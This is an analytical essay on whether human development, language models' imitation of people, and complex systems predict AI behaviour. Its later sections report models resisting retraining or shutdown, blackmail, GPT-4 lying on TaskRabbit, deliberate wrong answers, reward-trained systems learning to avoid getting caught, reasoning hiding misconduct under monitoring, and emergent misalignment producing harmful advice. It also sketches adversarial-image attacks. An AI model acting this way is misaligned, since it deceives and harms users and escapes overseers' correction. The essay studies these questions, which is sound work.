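It is hard to explain how crude circuits can reward sophisticated thoughts. A scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels shame, yet nothing in the brainstem could represent "admired colleague". *Social drives 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, works through a simpler case. The genome can build a crude detector that triggers a bad feeling when a big spider is in view, but it can't build one for having good reason to believe that a spider is behind the sofa. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from whatever concepts are active. Seeing spiders trains one of these circuits to respond to the idea of a spider. After that, believing a spider is behind the sofa is unpleasant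 even with your eyes closed.

Some of this has good support. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory requires the most built-in detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain has many training signals. The Thought Assessors are still a hypothesis, and the essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

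Byrnes traces kindness to two such rewards. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. This leads people to help, but also to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, since any of these stops the unpleasantness. *Approval Reward* comes from believing that people we like or admire think well of us. Over time it produces pride in being honest or compassionate, which helps explain why people don't always look away.

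Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that a powerful AI trained by reward would lack human social drives unless somebody built them in. An algorithm that searches for high-scoring actions will find whatever scores well, so training it not to lie teaches it to avoid getting caught. People also search for ways to get what they want, but their social drives change what they want. Byrnes makes an exception for systems that get their abilities by imitating humans.

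The strength of his argument therefore depends on how much of a system's ability comes from reward. It is fairly persuasive for a system trained from scratch on reward alone, because rewarding good circuit designs or chess wins would not favour sympathy for anyone, but much less so for a language model that already has a concept of kindness when reinforcement learning begins.

### How much of motivation is innate?

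Jacob Cannell thinks people need far fewer innate drives than Byrnes supposes. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he derives curiosity, fun, status-seeking and the desire for knowledge from *empowerment*, a drive to influence the future. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and the mechanisms behind empathy and love.

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues gave empowerment a mathematical definition in 2005. A common version is

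E = max I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that the actions carry about that state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If actions have predictable results, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Someone who can reach eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach only one has none. In simulations, programs whose only reward was an approximation of this measure have moved to the centres of rooms, used keys and escaped predators.

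In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AI safety*, Byrnes objects that no infant could work out which actions lead to influence. He thinks evolution supplied cruder drives, such as a fear of heights, that usually have the same effect. People also do things that increase their influence without knowing it. For example, a quick temper may deter rivals, though hot-tempered people seldom intend this. Cannell answers, in replies that Byrnes inserted into the post, that infants don't need to calculate anything. They learn to control their limbs because control is rewarding, and the same signal soon leads them to seek control over their parents' beliefs and moods. On this view, people learn to want status very early in life.

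Byrnes is more convincing where a mistake can be fatal, because an animal can't learn by trial and error which cliffs to avoid. The evidence on status is weaker, since a drive present from birth would look much the same in an adult as something learned in the first two years. Byrnes and Cannell also disagree less than they seem to. When Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, Cannell said this sounded reasonable.

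On both accounts, concern for others needs a separate source, which matters more for predictions about AI than where they differ. If Cannell is right, curiosity and a desire for influence will appear in almost any capable learner, because they help with almost any goal, but he doesn't derive empathy from influence. He even warns that a selfish AI and an altruistic one might be impossible to tell apart by what they say and do, since both would want power at first.

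Cannell proposes training AI systems to increase people's empowerment instead of the systems' own. He cites experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant program acted to keep another program's options open, without information about that program's goal. The assistant opened doors and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way. When it didn't plan far ahead, it blocked the other program from entering a tunnel with few exits, even though the tunnel led to the reward. Overprotective parents make a similar mistake. Keeping someone's options open is also different from caring about what they want, because people often want to give options up, for example by marrying or having children.

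### Intelligence without concern

If social drives are separate from intelligence, some people should be intelligent without having strong social drives, and people with psychopathy come close to this. In Big Think's *The neuroscience of extremes*, a researcher who studies the disorder describes it as a set of traits centred on callousness, including no real capacity for compassion or remorse, along with social dominance and boldness. She argues that the existence of people with psychopathy refutes the idea that everyone is fundamentally selfish, because if everyone were, nothing would set them apart.

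Psychopaths have roughly normal general intelligence. A 2013 meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found almost no correlation between psychopathic traits and intelligence test scores. So intelligence doesn't make people care about others, even if they grow up among people who do. This weakens the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI will work out for itself that it should be kind.

National Geographic reports that studies have traced psychopathic behaviour to a lack of empathy, which could mean that psychopaths can't sense what others feel or that they seldom bother to. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain areas that most people use for their own feelings responded less in the offenders than in other people. When they asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of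 the difference disappeared. This looks more like a lack of motive than a lack of ability, which fits Byrnes's account.

Genes also matter. Essi Viding and colleagues studied seven-year-old twins in 2005 and estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. The twins' shared home made almost no difference. But these findings are compatible with both Byrnes's and Cannell's views, because a heritable trait need not come from a missing innate reward. For example, children who feel little fear might learn less from a parent's anger and grow up callous for that reason.

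Many people with strong psychopathic traits never commit a serious crime, presumably because prison and a ruined reputation are bad for them too. Comparisons between psychopathy and AI tend to leave out this hopeful fact. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the norms and institutions that restrain people still don't constrain today's AI systems. An AI may therefore lack the reasons that even a callous person has to behave well.

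### One case or eight billion?

Steinhardt counted humanity as a single data point, but about eight billion people are now alive, and each of them learned separately. Which number is right depends on what we want to predict. Statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble one another. If any two of n cases have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

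independent cases. With eight billion people and a ρ of 0.01, this comes to about 100 cases. With a ρ of 0.5 it comes to 2. Here ρ measures how alike two people are compared with the whole range of minds we want to know about.

Humanity provides many useful cases for studying how upbringing affects generosity in creatures with human drives, because people vary a great deal in upbringing and ρ is therefore low. But it is little more than one case for studying what happens to a learner with quite different drives, because nearly everyone shares the same drives and ρ is close to 1. Psychopaths help with this second question because their drives seem to differ from other people's. Squirrels also help a little, as learners of a similar kind with different rewards.

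Billions of people have ended up caring about particular things in the world rather than about their own dopamine, so the claim that learners can come to value something besides reward is well supported. The claim that they will come to value other people's welfare has less support, because it rests on a single set of social drives.

### A childhood and a training run

What the human brain rewards stays the same for life, apart from scheduled changes such as puberty. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Affection for a friend survives partly because the friend's company stays pleasant. In AI training, developers might reward honesty for a week, reward passing tests for a month, and then freeze the parameters. A value learned in the first week could fade during the month. A bad value that survived to the end of training would remain,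 because ordinary use would not train it away.

People also have bodies, so they get tired and hungry, can't copy themselves, and will die. They get most of what they need from other people, so even a selfish person has reason to stay on good terms with others. A program can lack all of these needs and limits, so a drive that leads people to cooperate might lead a program to do something else.

Children learn to share and tell the truth among others who can hit back, tell a teacher or refuse to play. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers whether human decency depends on this rough equality of power. He reports that when he is tempted to lie, an image of being caught and ashamed comes to mind. An AI far more capable than the people around it might know that nobody would ever catch it. But Byrnes also observes that people care how they would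 look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, though they don't expect either to catch them in the ordinary way. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes leaves the question open. One leader's example can't settle it, and many other rulers would be counterexamples.

No one chooses a child's innate rewards. Parents can praise a child for being honest, but the praise works only if the child already cares what they think. AI developers can write the reward themselves, test many versions and keep the best, so they could in principle add something like sympathy. But evolution selected human drives by their effects over whole lives, while a developer usually scores a few minutes or hours of behaviour. In that time, an AI that only appears to care can score as well as one that does.

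## Models trained on human writing: likeness to people and its limits

Comparing an AI system with a growing child works only if neural networks learn roughly as brains do. Language models also have a more direct tie to people, because they learn from what people wrote. A program that learns chess only by playing against itself and a robot that learns to walk by trial and error both lack this tie.

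To predict text well, a model has to predict the people behind it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Human motives shape the text, and gradient descent fits the model's parameters to the text. Bartha's test for analogies requires a causal link of this sort, and in this case the link is known.

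### Imitation and shared mechanism

A language model could resemble people because it imitates them or because it shares the mechanisms behind their behaviour. An actor playing a man with a bad knee walks much like a man who has one, but if both were offered a thousand pounds to sprint for a bus, only the actor could do it. Resemblance through imitation ends when nothing keeps the imitation going, while a shared mechanism preserves the resemblance for as long as the mechanism lasts. Heavy reinforcement learning should help to show which kind of resemblance a model has.

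Developers often train a model for reward R while penalising it, with strength β, for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the training worked perfectly, the probability of each answer y would end up as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose a human-sounding answer starts out nine times as likely as a strange one. If both earn the same reward, it stays nine times as likely. If the strange answer earns one point more and β is 0.1, the strange answer ends up about 2,400 times as likely. So imitated habits should survive where the reward is indifferent to them and disappear where they cost points.

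A likeness that came from a shared mechanism would be harder to remove through reward. If people guess hastily because they have limited time to think, for instance, a system with the same limit should guess hastily too, even if it has never seen human text. The match between dopamine signals and a formula from machine learning is a likeness of this kind.

### Human errors in models

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that language models gave the intuitive wrong answer to such questions more often as they grew larger, up to GPT-3, and that ChatGPT then mostly answered correctly. Roughly as we would expect from imitation, the error became more common as models got better at copying people and less common once developers trained them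 to give correct answers, though ChatGPT may also have been better at arithmetic.

Newer models still share some errors with people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on 160 problems whose answer is the most plausible explanation of something. People scored 82.5 per cent on the problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8 per cent, worse than guessing, on those it got wrong. Across all the problems and models, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.67. Part of this overlap must come from problems that are hard for anybody or have a debatable official answer. But systems that work differently can fail on different problems, so the overlap is still some evidence that the models resemble people.

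Models reproduce other human quirks unevenly. People's survey answers, for example, depend on the order of the options. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people who chose one of them by 4.4 percentage points. The same change lowered it by 0.3 points for an OpenAI model and by 10.6 for one from Mistral. People gave the same answer to reworded questions about 85 per cent of the time, while eight of the nine models always did.

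*CogGym* (2026) includes a game in which people see the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judge whether 41 belongs with them. Only 18 per cent of a small group thought it likely, while three strong models answered yes in every run, because all the numbers are odd. People seem to weigh that rule against the examples all being in the teens and thirties. The researchers picked this case because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how often models and people disagree.

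### Centaur

Researchers can also train a model specifically to copy human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict each choice people made in 160 psychology experiments. The training data described the experiments in plain English and included more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to only 0.15 per cent of the original number.

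The researchers then tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. Its average error, on the same logarithmic scale that developers use for text prediction, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a participant actually made, while the specialised models assigned 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option.

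In one study, people were worse at predicting an artificial player's moves than other people's. Centaur reproduced this weakness, predicting human moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and artificial ones 35 per cent.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and removed the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions said to answer "J" every time, though a system that followed instructions would have answered only "J". On two tasks, it beat them when given only the list of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat their last choice.

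That criticism seems partly unfair, since Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people, and no participant obeyed the instruction about "J". Centaur also did better with the real instructions than without them. But the test shows that a model can fit human choices closely without working through the task as people do. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. So although Centaur is good evidence that imitation can capture fine details of human choice, it is weak evidence that the model and people share a mechanism.

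### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think imitation explains much of how AI assistants behave. In their account, a model first learns to simulate a huge number of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose replies the model writes when somebody uses the product. On this view, a developer who wants to predict what a training example will teach should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question.

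Some odd behaviour makes sense on this view. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, which presumably no developer had rewarded. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it went on to give the goal as making paperclips, as in Bostrom's story. Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity that marks the Assistant. The same pattern exists before the later training, when it represents helpful human characters. In a shorter public statement, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

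Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. A system might, for example, learn to switch between characters to keep users talking, even if none of the characters wanted that. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model predicted the puzzle 88 per cent of the time and the poisoning 1 per cent. In repeated versions of the test, the model's predictions before its later training were close to even. Something like the Assistant's preferences had affected how the model predicted the user's text.

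They expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character. Chess and Go programs show that reward alone can produce such behaviour from a random start. But in their experience, the account did not become worse at predicting behaviour in 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training. This may be because most of the rewarded behaviour was still something a helpful, knowledgeable person would do. The account seems less likely to hold for a system that runs hundreds of factories from sensor readings, since no human character has ever done that.

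### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the effect, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested to a bored user that expired medicines might make them feel pleasantly woozy.

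The comparisons are more informative than the headline result. Models trained on secure code didn't behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The character account explains this as an inference about who is speaking:

odds of malice after = odds before × P(example | malicious) ÷ P(example | well-meaning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious character would slip in insecure code half the time and a well-meaning one 5 per cent of the time. Each example of insecure code then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by ten, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become even after three examples. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the odds would barely change.

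Taken literally, the formula implies that 6,000 examples should have made a malicious character practically certain, but the model still answered most questions normally. This may be partly because careless or sarcastic characters would also fit the examples. Misbehaviour also became more common when the researchers asked for answers as computer code. A malicious person wouldn't become nicer when the conversation moved away from programming, so the model had partly learned a habit tied to a format.

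According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers disagree about why models learn general misbehaviour. Some point to a hidden bad character, others to the intent that the training examples imply, and others to the training process itself. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues for the training process explanation. They hold that models learn general misbehaviour because the training algorithm finds it more easily than misbehaviour confined to one topic. This could fit the character account, because a villainous character that the model has already learned might be what makes general misbehaviour easier to find.

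Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested for such a character in an open model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model identical answers to read, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced harmful answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Random changes of the same size had neither effect.

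This supports the idea that training draws on something the model already contains. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it didn't isolate the spread. And when Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley's code, the versions trained on code for teaching misbehaved at least as often as the others, the opposite of Betley's result.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and replies based on the same documents did. This makes sense if the model is learning about the Assistant, because a harmful reply in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a harmful document by a stranger.

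### Where the likeness breaks down

A person who spent a month writing insecure code might become a sloppy programmer, but probably wouldn't start advising unhappy wives to hire hitmen, as a model trained on such code did. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, models trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge after about 40 training steps. People's characters rarely change so fast or so widely. The closest human parallel is a reader who revises their opinion of a fictional character after one scene. Studying how people interpret characters may therefore help predict what training does to a model, even where the way people themselves change is a poor guide.

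Models also differ from people in their abilities. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people but that models had sometimes got wrong, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer every question in a group correctly four times.

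GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 per cent on single tries and 92.4 per cent on the strict measure. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore cluster on particular questions.

Individual people got 90.8 per cent of the final exam's original questions right, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person. But people and models found different questions hard. On the larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76 per cent) and best on vision (84 per cent). On the final questions, models ranged from 98 per cent on mathematics down to 83 per cent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to catch models out, which may exaggerate the contrast.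 Even so, the correlation is far from the +0.67 found on problems about plausible explanations. This may be because human writing contains plenty of reasoning for models to copy, but people seldom write down how they do visual tasks such as counting overlapping keys on a ring.

*HumanVQA* (2026) found 518 questions about images that at least 85 per cent of people answered correctly. All eleven strong models answered 261 of them correctly, and only two questions were missed by nine or more models, so the models don't all fail on the same questions. Visual errors made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers.

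Some visual errors are stranger. In an *adversarial image*, someone has changed each pixel so slightly that people see no difference, but a network gives a completely different answer. The attacker uses the same calculus as gradient descent, only changing the image instead of the parameters:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the network's error and ε is a tiny step. Tiny changes to each pixel add up because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a network adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the total by 15. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that researchers still haven't solved the problem and that language models are vulnerable to similar attacks.

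The comparison isn't quite fair to the networks, since nobody can measure the strength of every connection in a person's brain and calculate the picture most likely to fool that person. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone also found that people can often guess what label a network gave to an adversarial image. But no one has found a faint speckle that makes people mistake a panda for a gibbon.

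Marks and colleagues argue that inhuman errors don't refute their account, because the model may be simulating a competent person and failing, just as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic can't write a convincing mathematician. This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to test by looking at a model's abilities, since any strange mistake can be attributed to the model rather than to the person it simulates. The account is more useful for predicting what an assistant will try to do than whether it will succeed.

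### Using people to forecast abilities

Steinhardt proposed in 2022 using human abilities to predict which abilities models would gain next. An educated person could use a search engine, work on one project for a week, describe a photograph, learn a subject from a single textbook and remember yesterday's mistakes. Language models at the time could do few of these things reliably.

By the end of 2026, the list has held up fairly well. Models now use tools and work for long periods without help. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues note in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that coding agents may download software they need without being told to. They also cite an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. Models also answer most simple questions about pictures, though vision is still a weak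 point.

The way models learn has changed least. Ganguli estimates that language models train on about ten trillion words, a hundred thousand times as many as the about 100 million a person encounters. A released model also still loses what it works out during a task unless a program stores it.

Human development was a poor guide to the order in which models would gain abilities. Children count objects years before they can follow a proof, and hardly anyone would have expected a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis while models still miscounted coffee mugs. Human ability was also not an upper limit for models, since no mathematician had managed that proof. Even the successful forecasts are weaker evidence that models resemble people than they seem. Developers deliberately build what people can do and customers will pay for, so the forecast might have come true even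 if models and people had nothing else in common.

### Apes, actors and anthropomorphism

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that isn't human. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think it has distorted research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

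The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, though she might have just signed "water" and then "bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast and raised a chimpanzee called Nim, but he recorded and counted what Nim did. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of demands for an orange. After Terrace published, funding for the field collapsed.

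Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and loaded words such as "pretending". In a famous story, GPT-4 lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test that blocks robots. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers on purpose, but the researchers had told them to. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model with an actor, since we can't learn how actors behave at home by watching them play gangsters. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

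Their advice on controls seems sound, but the actor comparison is less convincing. Unlike an actor, who stops playing a part when the show ends, an assistant plays much the same part for every user, sometimes with access to real email and money. If it blackmails someone, the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model was playing a character. Betley's models also gave their worst advice in reply to ordinary questions, without an elaborate story to prompt it.

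Rejecting every comparison with humans would also lose useful predictions. Someone who knows that Claude's character dislikes harmful requests can guess that it will resist retraining that would make it comply, and Claude 3 Opus did resist in one experiment. Marks and colleagues point out that praising a child for bullying teaches something different from praising the child for playing a bully in the school play. By analogy, telling a model that cheating is allowed should limit what it learns from cheating, as it did in Jose and Stastny's experiment. Someone who considered only which outputs earned reward would have had no reason to expect this result.

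The ape research itself gives some reason for caution about relying on shared biology, since chimpanzees never learned to hold a conversation despite having brains much like ours. Language models hold millions of conversations a day without sharing any of that biology.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a fair way to test comparisons between models and humans. When a model told to finish its task at all costs ignores a command to shut down, the cause may only be that its instructions conflict. Researchers could set up the same conflict over which dessert to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the result. If it resists more when its own shutdown is at stake, the comparison with people has predicted something that conflicting instructions alone do not explain.

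## Complex systems: why steering misfires, and whether a neural network is one

Steinhardt most wants researchers to compare AI with complex systems, such as cities, economies, ecosystems and cultures. Attempts to steer these systems often go wrong. For example, a city builds a road to relieve a traffic jam, but new drivers fill the road and the jam returns. If neural networks are also complex systems, developers should expect attempts to shape them to misfire too.

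### Emergence, feedback and adaptation

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does it, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. The same quantum laws govern all of these molecules, but only the large one has a lasting handedness. Similarly, physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did so.

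These are cases of emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that are hard to predict from its parts. *Feedback* occurs when an effect changes its own cause. It can dampen a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. It can also amplify one, as when melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. *Self-organisation* is order that nobody directs. When a beehive gets too hot, each bee responds to the heat around it, and together they cool the hive.

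The parts of a *complex adaptive system* also change their behaviour in response to what happens to them, so the system may change because of an intervention.

Anderson cautioned that there "may well be no useful parallel" between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biology and culture.

### Steinhardt's argument

Steinhardt (2023), in *Complex systems are hard to control*, makes an argument with roughly these steps:

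1. Complex adaptive systems resist attempts to control them, or respond in unexpected ways.

2. They often develop goals that nobody chose, above all survival and growth.

3. Deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems.

4. So developers should expect neural networks to be hard to control and to develop such goals.

Steinhardt thinks the usual engineering methods don't solve this problem. Engineers often build in spare parts, for example, so that one failure doesn't stop the machine, but spare parts also make a system harder to change. If a city closes one street to reduce traffic, the cars may move to the next street. Engineers also often divide a machine into modules that they can test separately, which is difficult when every part keeps adjusting to the others.

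### Roads that fill up

*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) estimates how new roads affect traffic, using data on interstate highways and traffic in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Simply comparing areas with more and fewer roads could mislead, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Duranton and Turner therefore used the part of each area's road supply that they could predict from a 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. An explorer's route may have influenced where a highway runs today, but the explorer could hardly have chosen it in anticipation of how much people would want to drive in 1993.

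Their preferred estimate is that 1 per cent more road brings 1.03 per cent more driving, which leaves the traffic on each lane almost unchanged. They estimated that trucks accounted for 19 to 29 per cent of the extra traffic and households driving more for 9 to 39 per cent. People moving to the area explained some of the rest, and drivers switching from other roads explained at most a tenth. More buses didn't reduce traffic either, presumably because other drivers took the space that bus passengers had left.

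This is good evidence that people can cancel out an intervention by adapting to it. It doesn't support Steinhardt's version of the example, in which the new highways make congestion worse, because the estimate is too close to 1 to show a change in either direction. The effect is also very regular. The economist Anthony Downs proposed it as a law in 1962, and a planner who knows the law can try something other than building roads. Duranton and Turner suggest charging drivers. When Stockholm began charging them in 2006, traffic into and out of the city centre fell by about a fifth.

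### Cats, rabbits and a virus

The evidence from ecosystems is harder to interpret. By about 2000, conservationists had removed all the cats from Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica, because the cats were killing seabirds. Rabbits then multiplied and stripped much of the island's vegetation. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) attributes this to the removal of the cats, which had eaten rabbits.

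Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, replied that removing the cats was only one possible cause. Almost every year since 1978, managers had released a virus that kills rabbits, but supplies became unreliable in 1999, just as the last cats were disappearing. The vegetation had also had 20 years to recover, so the remaining rabbits had plenty to eat. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, but Dowding and colleagues pointed out that 2,000 breeding females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year. They added that planners had recognised in 1996 that rabbits might increase, although nobody had expected the virus to run out.

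Dowding and colleagues seem right that the data can't separate these causes. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Watching Macquarie Island transform after a massive intervention* later attributed the surge to all three together. The case still shows one way control is difficult. When two things change at once in a closely connected system, managers may not be able to tell which mattered, and so may not know what to correct.

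But they did eventually succeed. In 2007 the Tasmanian and Australian governments funded a $25 million campaign against rabbits, rats and mice all at once. Managers released a different rabbit virus, dropped poisoned bait from the air, and then sent in hunters with dogs. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Pests eradicated from Macquarie Island*, the hunters found only eight adult rabbits and one litter that had survived the bait.

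Managers have removed five vertebrate species from Macquarie Island since 1988 (Springer, 2016, *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*). Ten years after officials declared the island free of pests in 2014, a biologist walked through tussock grass twice his height (Australian Antarctic Division, *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*). The bait also killed some seabirds, which the managers had expected and accepted.

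### People who anticipate the policy

In an economy, people can respond to a policy before it takes effect. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that a model fitted to past data can make good short-term forecasts but give worthless advice about new policies. Such a model has the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is outside influences such as government policy, and e is random shocks. θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, they change x and keep θ fixed. But θ partly describes how people chose to spend, save and set prices under the old policy, and people who notice a new policy may choose differently.

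Household spending gives a simple example. Suppose people spend a fraction k of the income they expect to last, and save any windfall. An economist who plots spending against total income will find a slope of

k · Var(lasting income) ÷ [Var(lasting income) + Var(windfalls)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something varies. If k is 0.9 and lasting income accounts for two-thirds of the variance, the slope is 0.6. The economist might then predict that people will spend 60p of every extra pound they get from a tax cut. If the cut is permanent, they will actually spend about 90p. If everyone knows that it will last only a year, they will spend very little. The slope describes the past correctly but gives the wrong answer for both policies.

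Lucas was mainly attacking the belief that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Unemployment and inflation had often moved in opposite directions, but this depended on what people expected. Once people expected higher inflation, they allowed for it when they agreed wages and prices, and the benefit disappeared. Marcellino and Salmon note that many economists ignore the critique. Lucas thought people would usually adapt slowly, which may explain why ignoring it often does little harm in the short run.

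Something similar can happen in AI training. In their experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning showed signs of misconduct. As a result, the reasoning stopped being a useful guide to when the model was misbehaving.

### Does size make a system unstable?

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble from large systems. Let x be a list of how far each species is from its usual numbers. For small disturbances,

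dx/dt = −x + Bx

The term −x pulls each species back towards its usual numbers, and the table B contains the effects of the species on one another. Suppose there are S species and each affects any other with probability C. The effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. In a large system, disturbances almost certainly die out if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly grow if the left-hand side is greater than 1. The square root appears because each species is subject to about SC effects, some positive and some negative, which partly cancel. The sum of n such effects is typically about σ√n in size. The system is stable only if this is smaller than the pull back to normal, which has a strength of 1.

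When σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, the limit for stability is about 111 species. With 100 species, the left-hand side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the system recovers from a small disturbance. With 200 species, it is 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, and the disturbance grows.

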